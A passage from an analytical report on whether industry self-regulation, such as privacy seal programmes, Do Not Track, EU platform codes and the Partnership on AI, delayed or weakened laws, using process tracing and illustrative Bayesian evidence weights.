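Parliament might have dropped the duty to publish because it was expensive to enforce, because privacy lawyers objected, or because a new government came in. The hardest alternative to rule out is that the same companies also lobbied directly. If their lobbyists would have won without the code, the body did not pre-empt the law, however much the companies gained.

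The best way to test a claim that an industry code led parliament to drop a reporting duty is to compare cases. If parliament dropped five reporting duties and the code covered only one of them, the code is a poor explanation. If parliament dropped only the duty that the code covered, the claim is much stronger. The claim is weaker if a neighbouring country dropped the same duty without having a code. Other reasons for dropping the duty may appear in impact assessments, budget papers and other lobby groups' position papers.

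In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), the Berkeley political scientist David Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations can be compatible. For example, cost may have turned some members against the duty while the code gave others an excuse to oppose it. A researcher can then say that the code contributed, but can rarely say how much.

### What one piece of evidence is worth

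Process tracing means weighing individual pieces of evidence about a single case. Collier, who teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story, treats each piece of evidence as a test of a claim. He sorts these tests by whether a true claim must pass them and whether passing is enough to confirm the claim.

A true claim must pass a hoop test, but a false one often passes too. Smoking-gun evidence is rare unless the claim is true, though many true claims lack it. Doubly decisive evidence must be present if the claim is true and is rare if it is false, but researchers seldom find any. Straw-in-the-wind evidence has neither property. Collier warned against applying these categories rigidly, and in his addendum he recommends newer work that uses probabilities. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines for that approach.

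All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at any records, we think the campaign group has a 30 per cent chance of being right. We then learn that companies funded the body. We would expect to find this in 95 per cent of cases where such a claim is true, but also in 80 per cent of cases where it is false, because companies fund most of these bodies anyway. The new probability is

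(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34 per cent

Now suppose we find a lawmaker's note that gives the body's code as the reason for dropping the duty. Such a note might turn up in only 30 per cent of cases where the claim is true, but in 5 per cent of cases where it is false. Starting again from 30 per cent, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.09 / 0.125, or 72 per cent.

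| Evidence | Found in true cases | Found in false cases | Belief if we find it | Belief if we look and it isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies funded the body | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Lawmaker's note drops the rule because of the code | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

Evidence that companies funded an ethics body barely supports a campaign group's claim that the body pre-empted a law, but the absence of company funding would nearly refute it. A note in which a lawmaker says they changed their mind because of the body would strongly support the claim. Failing to find such a note weakens the claim only a little, since most lawmakers do not write down why they changed their minds.

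The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent. Love's finding is a reason to think officials may cite a code as cover for a decision they made on other grounds. If that happened in 15 per cent of cases where the claim is false, the note would raise our belief only to 46 per cent.

Methodologists disagree about such sums. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) criticised them, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defended them in reply. One sticking point is that the sums need hypotheses that exclude each other. "The code stopped the duty" and "cost stopped the duty" could both be true, so the choice has to be between "the code made a difference" and "the code made no difference". The percentages are guesses, but writing them down forces an accuser to estimate how often an innocent body would leave the same evidence.

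### Counting seats and counting agreements

Critics often infer influence from the number of company seats on a committee, such as JTC 21, or the number of meetings between companies and officials. These numbers show access, and like the evidence about funding, they are weak evidence of influence. Ten independent facts of that strength would raise a 30 per cent belief to about 70 per cent. But if a company founded a body, pays for it and sits on its board, that is closer to one fact than three, and counting it three times inflates the result.

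How much a group lobbies is also a poor guide to its influence. Dür notes that groups may lobby hard to impress their own members, or hardly at all because officials have already given them what they want. He cites an American project on 98 policy issues in which a group's money was a weak predictor of success and business did only slightly better than others. But Tran and colleagues cite research by Yackee and co-authors in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final US rules. Their own study covered 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than the others did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies win by giving agencies large amounts of research, at least through public comments.

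Larger tallies have the same limit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. It calls capture an emergency but states that it does not try to quantify the extent of capture.

The other error is to infer influence from agreement between a law and a company's wishes. Carpenter lists innocent explanations, including that the public and the industry sometimes want the same thing. For example, influence isn't needed to explain why a code and a law both forbid scoring job applicants by race. Agreement can also arise because companies want a law that makes their own practices compulsory for their rivals, which is the reverse of pre-emption. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues.

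An unusual feature shared by a law and an industry code is better evidence of influence than general agreement between them. If a law repeats an odd definition found only in the industry's code, its drafters probably took it from there. Dür expects comparisons of what groups wanted with what they got to overestimate influence, and process tracing to underestimate it, so he recommends combining the two methods where possible.

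### What experts can tell us

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024 about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked them to suggest additions and say which channels mattered most at the time.

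| Channel | Meaning | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem and the likely solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with prestige or expertise | 7 |
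| Media capture | Influencing journalists and coverage | 7 |

Industry ethics bodies fit best under agenda-setting. Interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies and their voluntary commitments to the White House would set the terms for regulation. Only one person raised procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. Most feared that rules would be too weak or missing, but most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

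Interviews like these can reveal channels that leave no public record and help researchers learn which documents to request, but they cannot measure effect. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting show how many interviews raised it as important, and the table that Wei and colleagues handed out may have prompted some of them. Dür warns that all such research captures perceptions of influence. In his field, campaigners complained that business had all the power over European trade policy, while business lobbyists complained about the campaigners. Experts may also repeat what everybody believes, for example that big companies are powerful. In process tracing, an expert's general opinion is therefore weak evidence, known as a "straw in the wind". The account of an expert who was in the room and remembers why a clause was removed is much stronger evidence, especially if a document supports it.

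### The score sheet

Each test gets one of four marks: for the claim, partly for it, against it, or unknown. "Unknown" is a separate mark because missing documents don't show that the claim is false. The claim fails if no law was likely, if the law did not become less likely, later or weaker, or if the same change would have happened without the body. If companies did not run the body, someone else may have used it to avoid legislating, such as the government that set it up. The claim is weaker, but not refuted, if there is no record of anyone using the body this way.

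| Test | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | A formal proposal with a date and a probable majority | No plan for a law, even in internal papers |
| Control | Affected companies could choose the board or block the text | Outsiders decided, and company money bought no say |
| Use | An official gave the body's work as the reason for a particular cut or delay | The files are open and nobody cited it, or officials cited it as a reason for more law |
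| Change | After the body acted, the bill died or a clause became later or weaker | The clause stayed or got tougher, or changed before the body acted |
| Alternatives | Comparable clauses that the body's work did not cover survived | The same change happened where no such body was active |

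## Earlier cases to compare with: online privacy, Do Not Track and European platform codes

The score sheet is easier to fill in for an old dispute than for a current one, because there has been time for the law to pass or fail and for companies to keep or break their promises. In 1997, American companies began promising to police their own use of personal data online, and the United States still has no general privacy law. People who distrust voluntary AI commitments often bring up this history. In an opinion piece, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), Griffin, a policy executive at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed to decades of companies ignoring their own rules. But a company can break its promise without having stopped a law, so the two need separate evidence.

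### Privacy promises and surveys, 1997 to 2000

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, judged websites by four principles. A site should tell people what it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct it (access) and keep it safe (security). If a company published a privacy promise and broke it, the FTC could treat that as deception. But according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), it had no general power to make companies publish such promises, except on children's sites, and needed Congress to grant it that power.

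In June 1998 the FTC published a survey of more than 1,400 websites. In its representative sample of US commercial sites, 92 per cent collected personal information, 14 per cent told visitors anything about it and 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Billy Tauzin, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. The FTC immediately asked Congress for a law on children's data. It did not yet ask for one covering adults, because industry leaders had committed to finding their own solutions, but it presented Congress with a model law to use if they failed.

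By then companies could cite two main schemes. TRUSTe, launched in June 1997, licensed websites to display a privacy seal. An internet commerce consortium founded it with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so it was not purely a company project. TRUSTe could plant traceable entries in a site's database to check whether the site removed people who asked to be taken out, and it could send in outside auditors.

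The Online Privacy Alliance was a coalition of companies and trade associations that a former FTC commissioner, Christine Varney, set up in 1998. It announced its guidelines on 22 June, the same month as the FTC's survey. Members agreed to post a privacy policy covering the four principles, but the Alliance didn't check whether they complied or punish those that didn't. Even so, TRUSTe and other seal programmes based their own rules on the guidelines.

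The next two years brought a lot more privacy notices and rather less privacy.

| Share of sites that | Sample | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told visitors anything about data use | Wider sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Told visitors anything about data use | Busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Addressed all four principles, at least in part | Wider sample | not reported | 10% | 20% |
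| Addressed all four principles, at least in part | Busiest sites | not reported | 22% | 42% |

Part of the jump from 14 to 66 per cent comes from a change in sampling. The FTC drew its wider 1998 sample from a business register that included sites few people visited. Mary Culnan of Georgetown University, who ran the 1999 surveys with industry funding, drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers. The figures for the busiest sites are a fairer comparison, and they were already much higher in 1998.

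In July 1999 a majority of the commissioners decided that a law on online privacy was "not appropriate at this time". *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the staff paper that set out the decision, commended the Alliance's guidelines and the seal programmes, but admitted that only a small minority of sites had joined a seal programme. This is about the best evidence one can expect on the use test, because the officials who could ask for a law praised the industry's work by name and put off asking for one.

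The FTC changed its mind about self-regulation within a year. In February and March 2000, one group of its staff recorded what each site collected and printed every privacy statement they found, and another group graded the statements. The wider sample had 335 sites, each with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Even a line such as "This is a Secure Order Form" counted as a disclosure, which explains why 88 per cent of sites disclosed something but only 20 per cent of those collecting identifying data addressed, even in part, all four principles of notice, choice, access and security. Some defenders of self-regulation thought access and security too complicated to demand of every site, so the FTC also counted the sites that met the standards for notice and choice alone, and found that 41 per cent did. Only 8 per cent displayed a privacy seal.

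In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law. Orson Swindle, one of the two who did not join the majority, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of course unwarranted (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*).

The advertising networks had meanwhile made their own offer. They placed banner ads on thousands of unrelated websites and used cookies, small files stored in the browser, to build profiles of the people who saw the ads. Most visitors did not know the networks existed. In November 1999 eight networks, including DoubleClick, announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop on profiling. After long discussions with FTC and Commerce Department staff, they promised to have websites tell visitors about the profiling, to let people opt out, and to accept either an outside enforcement programme or audits with published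 results.

The commissioners called this a solid scheme that covered over 90 per cent of the industry by revenue and ads served, but they still asked for a law. The Federal Trade Commission's *Online Profiling* (2000) argued that only a law could bind the rest of the industry, new companies and members who later dropped out. Under the proposed law, a company following approved industry principles would count as complying, much as a company following a harmonised standard does under the AI Act. In this report's terms, the commissioners were asking Congress to let the industry's code shape the law.

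Swindle thought it wrong to regulate a whole industry because of a tenth of it, especially when the Commission's majority could not say which companies were in that tenth. He also feared that companies would stop writing codes if they faced a law even after writing a good one. That is a real drawback, and it fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies restrain themselves only if they gain something by it.

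### The reversal of 2001

Congress did not pass the law before the elections of November 2000, and the new president, George W. Bush, appointed Timothy Muris chairman of the FTC. In an October 2001 speech, *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable law. He pointed to a 1999 act that had just forced banks to send customers privacy notices, producing a mass of paper that few people could understand. He also argued that experts disagreed about what access and security should mean, that a law for websites alone made little sense when companies collected more data offline, and that compliance costs mattered more now that the internet was growing more slowly. He promised 50 per cent more resources for privacy and "more law enforcement, not more laws".

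Muris's argument against a law did not depend on the industry having solved the problem, though he did call its response impressive. He said that only 2 per cent of sites had any form of privacy notice in 1998, against virtually all of the most popular sites in 2000. This comparison overstated the improvement. The 2 per cent was the share of sites in the wide sample with a *comprehensive* policy, and 71 per cent of the most popular sites already had some disclosure in 1998. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners objected that, without a law, companies that had already adopted fair practices would lose out.

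What happened to the schemes next is the most damaging part of the story for the industry. In a history written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group that campaigns for stronger privacy protection, Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, traced them through archived web pages and earlier research:

- The Online Privacy Alliance shows little or no activity after 2001.
- The NAI was down to two members by 2002. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that the promised audits took place. The NAI had handed enforcement to TRUSTe, which was itself an NAI member for a year and which stopped reporting separately on NAI complaints in 2006.
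- A data brokers' group, formed in 1997, dissolved in September 2001. It said the new banking act had made its rules unnecessary, but the act did not cover its members.
- A group including IBM, Ford and AT&T formed in June 2000, just after the FTC asked for a law, to promote self-regulation. It announced a campaign worth at least $30 million and was gone by the middle of 2002.

Then in 2008, when the FTC took an interest in online advertising again, the NAI published new principles and its membership grew.

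Gellman and Dixon concluded that companies had built the schemes to hold off regulators and let them decay once the threat of regulation had passed. The dates fit that reading very well, especially the 2008 revival. But the dot-com crash was also putting online advertising companies out of business, which must be why some NAI members left. The history also didn't cover TRUSTe in detail, though it outlasted the other schemes. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 and was also criticised. Gellman and Dixon cite the researcher Ben Edelman, who found in 2006 that 5.4 per cent of the sites with its seal were untrustworthy by a security firm's ratings, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites.

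### Would Congress have acted on privacy?

Two neighbouring issues help with the alternatives test, because Washington did regulate them.

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months after the FTC asked for it in 1998. The same Congress, facing much the same companies, could therefore legislate on online privacy when the FTC wanted it to, which makes the FTC's decision to wait on a law for adults look more important. But a law for adults would have been harder to pass. Protecting children is popular with nearly everyone, and only 1 per cent of the children's sites surveyed had asked for parents' consent before collecting or disclosing a child's data.

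The other is telemarketing. The Direct Marketing Association ran a voluntary list of people who did not want sales calls. Consumers had to write a letter or pay by credit card to join, and the list bound only the association's members. At its peak it had fewer than 5 million enrolments, according to *Privacy Self Regulation*, a 2005 critique. Muris proposed a national do-not-call list in the same speech in which he declined to ask for an online privacy law. The government list opened in 2003 and replaced the industry scheme. The FTC could create it by amending its existing telemarketing rule, without a new privacy act from Congress.

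Even after the schemes had decayed and Congress could no longer believe that companies were handling the problem themselves, it did not legislate. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that major bills failed in 2022 and 2024 and that the latest one, the SECURE Data Act, has little chance in 2026. Members disagree about how strong a national standard should be and whether it should pre-empt state laws. Republicans want one rule for businesses, while Democrats and privacy groups do not want to lose stronger state protections. Lawmakers from California and other states with their own privacy laws helped to defeat earlier bills.

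Self-regulation may still be partly to blame, because the dispute over state laws was not yet an obstacle in 2000. No state had a comprehensive privacy law until California passed one in 2018, so a national law then would have overridden very little state law. A two-year delay around 2000 may have mattered more than the same delay later.

The evidence supports only the claim that industry promises delayed the FTC's request for a law from 1998 to 2000. The commissioners gave those promises as a reason for waiting. Egorov and Harstad's model predicts such a delay when a regulator hopes that companies will act first. The request came only months before an election that changed the FTC's leadership. Whether Congress would have passed a law in 1999 is unknown. At a hearing in May 2000, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in some kind of action, according to FindLaw's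 *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*, but they had no particular bill in front of them.

### Do Not Track

A browser sends a few lines of technical information with every request for a page. Do Not Track added another line, which carried a 1 if the user objected to tracking and a 0 if the user agreed to it. By 2018 all the major browsers could send this signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). It had no effect unless the website or advertising company receiving it chose to act on it.

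In December 2010 FTC staff proposed a mechanism of this kind and said that either a law or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could create it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, set up a working group in 2011. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* lists former participants from Microsoft, Adobe, Nielsen, Comcast, eBay and the revived NAI, along with academics and invited privacy advocates. At one time the group's two chairs came from Adobe and Intel.

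The group worked on two texts. The first defined the signal, and members had largely finished it by 2013. The second, whose successive editors came from Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, had to define what a site must do when it received the signal. Here the members could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting and keeping records of what a person did across different websites. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing ads based on those records than to stop collecting them, because they also used the data to measure audiences and detect fraud. If someone read about knee surgery on one site and then visited a newspaper's site, the advertisers' approach would keep the newspaper from showing ads for knee braces, but an advertising network could still have a record of both visits.

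Microsoft made things worse in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default set by Microsoft did not reflect a choice by the user. In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposed text, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance, a consortium of trade associations, walked out. The advertisers could not dictate the standard, but most of them made it useless by ignoring it.

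Legislators were active throughout the early years. In 2011 Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would have required the FTC to write and enforce Do Not Track rules. Representative Jackie Speier had a similar bill in the House. In February 2012 the White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, asked Congress to enact it, and proposed that companies and advocates write enforceable codes in the meantime. At the same time, the Digital Advertising Alliance promised to honour a browser signal. That June, Rockefeller's committee held a hearing on whether self-regulation was adequate (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need for Privacy Protections*, 2012).

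The Digital Advertising Alliance is a more likely case of pre-emption than the W3C group. It already ran a programme in which an icon on an advertisement led to an opt-out page, and a defence of the programme in the trade publication Digiday openly described its principles as a response to the concerns of the FTC and Congress. The article cited 1.5 million visits to the programme's website as a success, but visits do not show how many people opted out or whether anyone stopped collecting their data.

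The W3C group probably did not stop a law. Rockefeller's bill never got out of committee, and it would then have had to pass a Republican House. Congress's inaction after the group broke down is clearer evidence. If legislators had been holding back to give the group a chance, they should have returned to the bill after the 2013 walkout. Rockefeller had reintroduced it that year, and it died again. Congress also did nothing with the draft privacy law that the White House published in 2015. The group may still have set advocates back, since they spent two years on its meetings while a sympathetic senator ran the committee, but there is no sign that they had a majority for a law.

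The W3C stopped developing the compliance text because of "lack of adoption", according to a 2016 draft charter, and closed the group on 17 January 2019. A draft closure notice blamed W3C members for being unwilling to implement the standard, but Seltzer, the group's former W3C staff contact, wanted to blame websites instead.

The main difficulty with Do Not Track was not technical. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, does much the same job, and California's privacy rules require businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

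### The European codes that led to a law

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct on hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the material where necessary. The Commission then had outside organisations report posts to the companies and record what happened. In the first round, late in 2016, the companies reviewed 40 per cent of the reports within a day and removed 28 per cent of the posts. By 2020 the figures were 90 and 71 per cent. In 2022 both were about 64 per cent.

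Germany legislated without waiting for the improvement. The companies had made a similar promise to its justice minister, Heiko Maas, in 2015. Tests in early 2017 found that Twitter deleted 1 per cent of the illegal posts that users reported, Facebook 39 per cent and YouTube 90 per cent. Maas proposed a law with fines of up to €50 million, and parliament passed it that June. It gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, a time limit from the voluntary promise, so the promise shaped the law without softening it.

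The EU disinformation code followed a similar course. In April 2018 the European Commission asked platforms and advertisers to write a code within months and said it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed one that autumn. A panel of media, academic and civil society representatives complained that it contained no measurable objectives. In September 2020 the Commission found that companies applied the code inconsistently and that its voluntary nature limited its effectiveness.

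Three months later the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. Platforms must now let users report illegal content and must explain their removal decisions. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

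The codes stayed in use under the act. A very large platform can use a code as one way to reduce the risks it has identified, and auditors check whether it has kept the commitments it made under that code. The Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether a platform broke the law. Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023 and remained subject to the act. In 2025 the Commission brought revised versions of both codes into this system.

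The codes may have delayed binding legislation by four years, from 2016 to 2020, and the Commission did prefer voluntary measures for part of that time. But in 2018 it proposed a binding law on terrorist content, although it already had a voluntary forum with companies on that subject, so a voluntary scheme did not stop it from legislating when it wanted to. A critic could also object that the act does not ban lawful falsehoods and leaves most of that problem to the disinformation code, but freedom of expression would have made such a ban very hard to pass.

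### What separates the cases

| Test | US online privacy | Do Not Track | EU platform codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Partly: a model law and interested senators, no known majority | Partly: bills and a White House plan, no known majority | For: the Commission could propose a law and had said it might |
| Control | For, except that TRUSTe had a rights group among its founders | Partly: companies could not dictate the text but could ignore it | Partly: companies made the promises, the Commission measured them |
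| Use | For in 1999, against in 2000 | Partly: officials left room for self-regulation | Against: the Commission cited the code's failings |
| Change | Partly: the FTC's request came two years later | Partly: the bills died, as did later ones | Against: a stricter law passed, possibly later |
| Alternatives | Unknown | Against: no law after the group broke down either | Unknown for the possible delay |

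The power to make binding rules explains more of the pattern than anything else. The FTC could recommend an online privacy law, but it had to persuade Congress, where a bill can die without anyone voting against it. For telemarketing, the FTC could write the rule itself, and it did so despite an industry scheme. The European Commission cannot pass laws alone either, but it decides when to propose one, and the Parliament and the Council then have to respond. An official who can write or propose binding rules can move to replace a voluntary scheme that fails, but when only Congress can act, the scheme may only have to outlast one chairman.

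Industry coverage is a weaker guide to whether self-regulation prevents a law than Malhotra's experiments suggest. The NAI covered over 90 per cent of its market, but the FTC still asked for a law, citing the companies that had not joined. The four companies that signed the hate speech code ran some of the largest platforms in Europe, and legislation followed there too. Near-complete coverage did persuade Swindle, who was already sceptical of regulation. Wide membership may sway voters and undecided legislators more than officials who have surveyed the companies.

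Those officials relied heavily on measurement. The FTC reversed its position after its staff read the privacy statements and found little in them, and German ministers acted after testers counted the deleted posts. Compliance with Do Not Track was never measured in this way, because without an agreed meaning of "tracking" nobody could say which companies had failed to comply.

A deadline helps only if somebody is prepared to act on it. In July 1998 the FTC told Congress that the government would need more authority unless companies had broad, effective programmes in place by the end of that year. A year later the FTC still declined to ask for a law. In 2012 advertisers promised to honour a browser signal, but the promise lapsed with no penalty. The European Commission also set dates for the disinformation code, and its full assessment took until September 2020. But the Commission could then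 formally propose legislation itself, which the FTC could not.

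## Was a law in prospect? The Partnership on AI

By 1998 the FTC had a model privacy law ready to show Congress. When five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, no government seems to have had anything comparable for AI. The claim that the Partnership pre-empted a general AI law is therefore weak on the first test. Critics have a better case on software that scores defendants before trial and on facial recognition, two narrower subjects that lawmakers took up soon afterwards.

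### How the founders talked about regulation

The New York Times made the plan public on 1 September 2016 in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been meeting to write ethical standards for AI. According to the article, people in the industry worried that regulators would write rules for their work, so they were designing a "self-policing organization". The reporter did not attribute that motive to anyone by name, and his information on the talks came from people who were not authorized to speak. An early criticism, mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), objected that outsiders could not see how these companies defined benefit and harm.

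The article also covered a new Stanford University report on AI. Its panel thought attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from field to field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who funded the Stanford project, was also one of the executives planning the Partnership. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the report, denied that the panel opposed all regulation. David Kenny of IBM accepted that government had a role but complained that policies often lag behind technology.

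The companies launched the Partnership on 28 September and played down politics. Their announcement, quoted in Fortune (2016), promised research and best practices and said the group "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Suleyman (2016), a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the Partnership's first two chairs, wrote about openness and accountability in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* but did not mention regulation. Horvitz said the group was not opposed to including government bodies, according to domain-b's *Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM join hands on AI* (2016). The New York Times' launch story, quoted in New Savanna's *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots* (2016), suggested that the group would "perhaps ease corporate anxiety over the prospect of government regulation".

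This is reasonable evidence that some founders wanted to keep regulators away. It is not evidence that any regulator was on the way.

### What lawmakers were considering in 2016

Lawmakers were considering very little that would have bound AI developers. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues cite a tally of AI-related bills that lists only one for 2016.

The EU had already passed its most relevant law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in April 2016, five months before the Partnership existed. That law restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone. The nearest thing to a prospective AI law was a 2016 draft report in which a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose liability rules for robots. Parliament adopted the report in February 2017, but the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. Much of the other official work consisted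 of studies, such as a 2016 study of the ethics of cyber-physical systems by Parliament's research service, which Walz and Firth-Butterfield cite in *Implementing Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*.

New York City came closer to a binding rule. In August 2017 a council member proposed that companies publish the source code of algorithms used by city agencies. Healthcare Innovation's *Artificial intelligence rules more of your life. Who rules AI?* reports that critics at the time saw the industry's ethics alliances as an effort to blunt such rules. The council dropped the requirement and voted in December to set up a task force instead. But the Partnership can hardly have been the reason, because its first working groups did not start until 2018 and it had no finished work for anyone to cite.

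Officials may have held back because they expected the industry to resist, as Dür warns. But the Partnership on AI did not exist before September 2016, so it cannot explain why there were no earlier drafts.

The quiet period ended soon afterwards. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, and state and federal legislators introduced a series of bills on it. So the prospect test has to be applied again to each of these bans and bills.

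### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame wrote the best-known case against the Partnership, The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, under its director, Joichi Ito. The lab belonged to the Partnership, so parts of the article rest on internal emails and meetings. The argument has five premises:

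1. In 2018 technology companies faced scandals and campaigns for legal limits on uses such as facial recognition by police.
2. They answered with voluntary principles and tools for measuring "fairness", which turned a debate about whether to use a technology into one about how to adjust it.
3. Lawmakers can leave a technology unregulated, require adjustments that hardly reduce profits, or restrict or ban it. Companies accept the first two options and fight restrictions and bans.
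4. Companies and technology investors paid for university research on ethics, which gave this approach academic respectability.
5. The Partnership took the same approach to lawmakers, and its non-profit members lent it credibility without having any power in it.

Ochigame concluded that the promotion of ethical AI was a "strategic lobbying effort" to avoid enforceable restrictions.

The premises about the scandals and the industry's response are easy to document. In 2018 reporters revealed Facebook's data breach, Google's work on Pentagon drone footage and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police. Between January and September, Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM all published AI principles or tools for detecting bias. Microsoft also lobbied in Washington State for a law that would require bias tests for facial recognition instead of banning it. This fits the account of what companies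 accept.

The premise about universities is weaker. Ito's lab and a Harvard centre ran a $27 million fund for research on AI ethics. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI, and much of the money came from the founders of eBay and LinkedIn. LinkedIn's founder also sat on Microsoft's board. These ties show that industry had access to academics, but computer scientists might have worked on measuring bias anyway, because their methods suit the problem. Ochigame also grants that some of the resulting research is useful.

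The evidence on the Partnership comes mainly from a dispute in California. In August 2018 the governor signed S.B. 10, a law that was to end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessment tools. These are programs that score defendants to help decide who stays in jail before trial. The law told the state's Judicial Council to deal with bias in them. That November the Partnership's staff saw "room to impact this legislation", so they asked academic members to help write a statement to the council.

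Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, because the tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which reflect where police look as well as what people do. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, such as valid data, transparency and later evaluation. One colleague wrote that "neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI" (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Partnership, respectively, are the ACLU and PAI). Ito agreed at least in part. He told a hedge fund chairman, David Siegel, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the lab in the Partnership.

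Ito's email is good evidence that the Partnership's statement was weakened, because he was complaining in private about a group his own lab belonged to. It is less clear that the weaker statement led to a weaker law. S.B. 10 already allowed the tools, and a list of minimum requirements would have made it stricter, though still much looser than the ban Ochigame wanted. The Partnership's final text also reported that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum in November 2020, before it took effect.

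Ochigame explains the Partnership's concession on hearings by noting that none of its major companies sold pretrial risk tools, so they lost nothing by making it. All five founders worked on facial recognition, on which the Partnership took no position. We would expect this contrast if companies shaped the Partnership's output where they had money at stake, but with only two subjects to compare, it could also be a coincidence.

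Ito and Suleyman discussed in a private meeting how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said they had started with nobler intentions, but their intentions have no bearing on whether the Partnership pre-empted a law.

### Who has power in the Partnership

Non-profits formally have as much power as companies in the Partnership on AI. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from each, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. The first full board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. The board approves the research strategy and every new member, but directors do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. Companies contribute annually to general funds and cannot earmark the money for a project.

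With equal numbers, the companies cannot outvote the non-profits, but either side can win if just one director from the other side votes with it. The balance also depends on who counts as a non-profit. According to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017), one of the six non-company directors in January 2017 was Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory but is now one of the largest AI developers, and Amodei runs Anthropic, another of the largest.

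Money gives companies a less formal kind of power. The six companies on the Partnership on AI's first board supplied its original multi-year grants. Tax filings in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Partnership on AI* show contributions of about $6.0 million in 2021 and $5.8 million in 2022. In 2025 companies provided 53 per cent of revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Losing either group of funders would seriously harm the Partnership. In 2026 the philanthropic coalition Humanity AI gave it a further $500,000.

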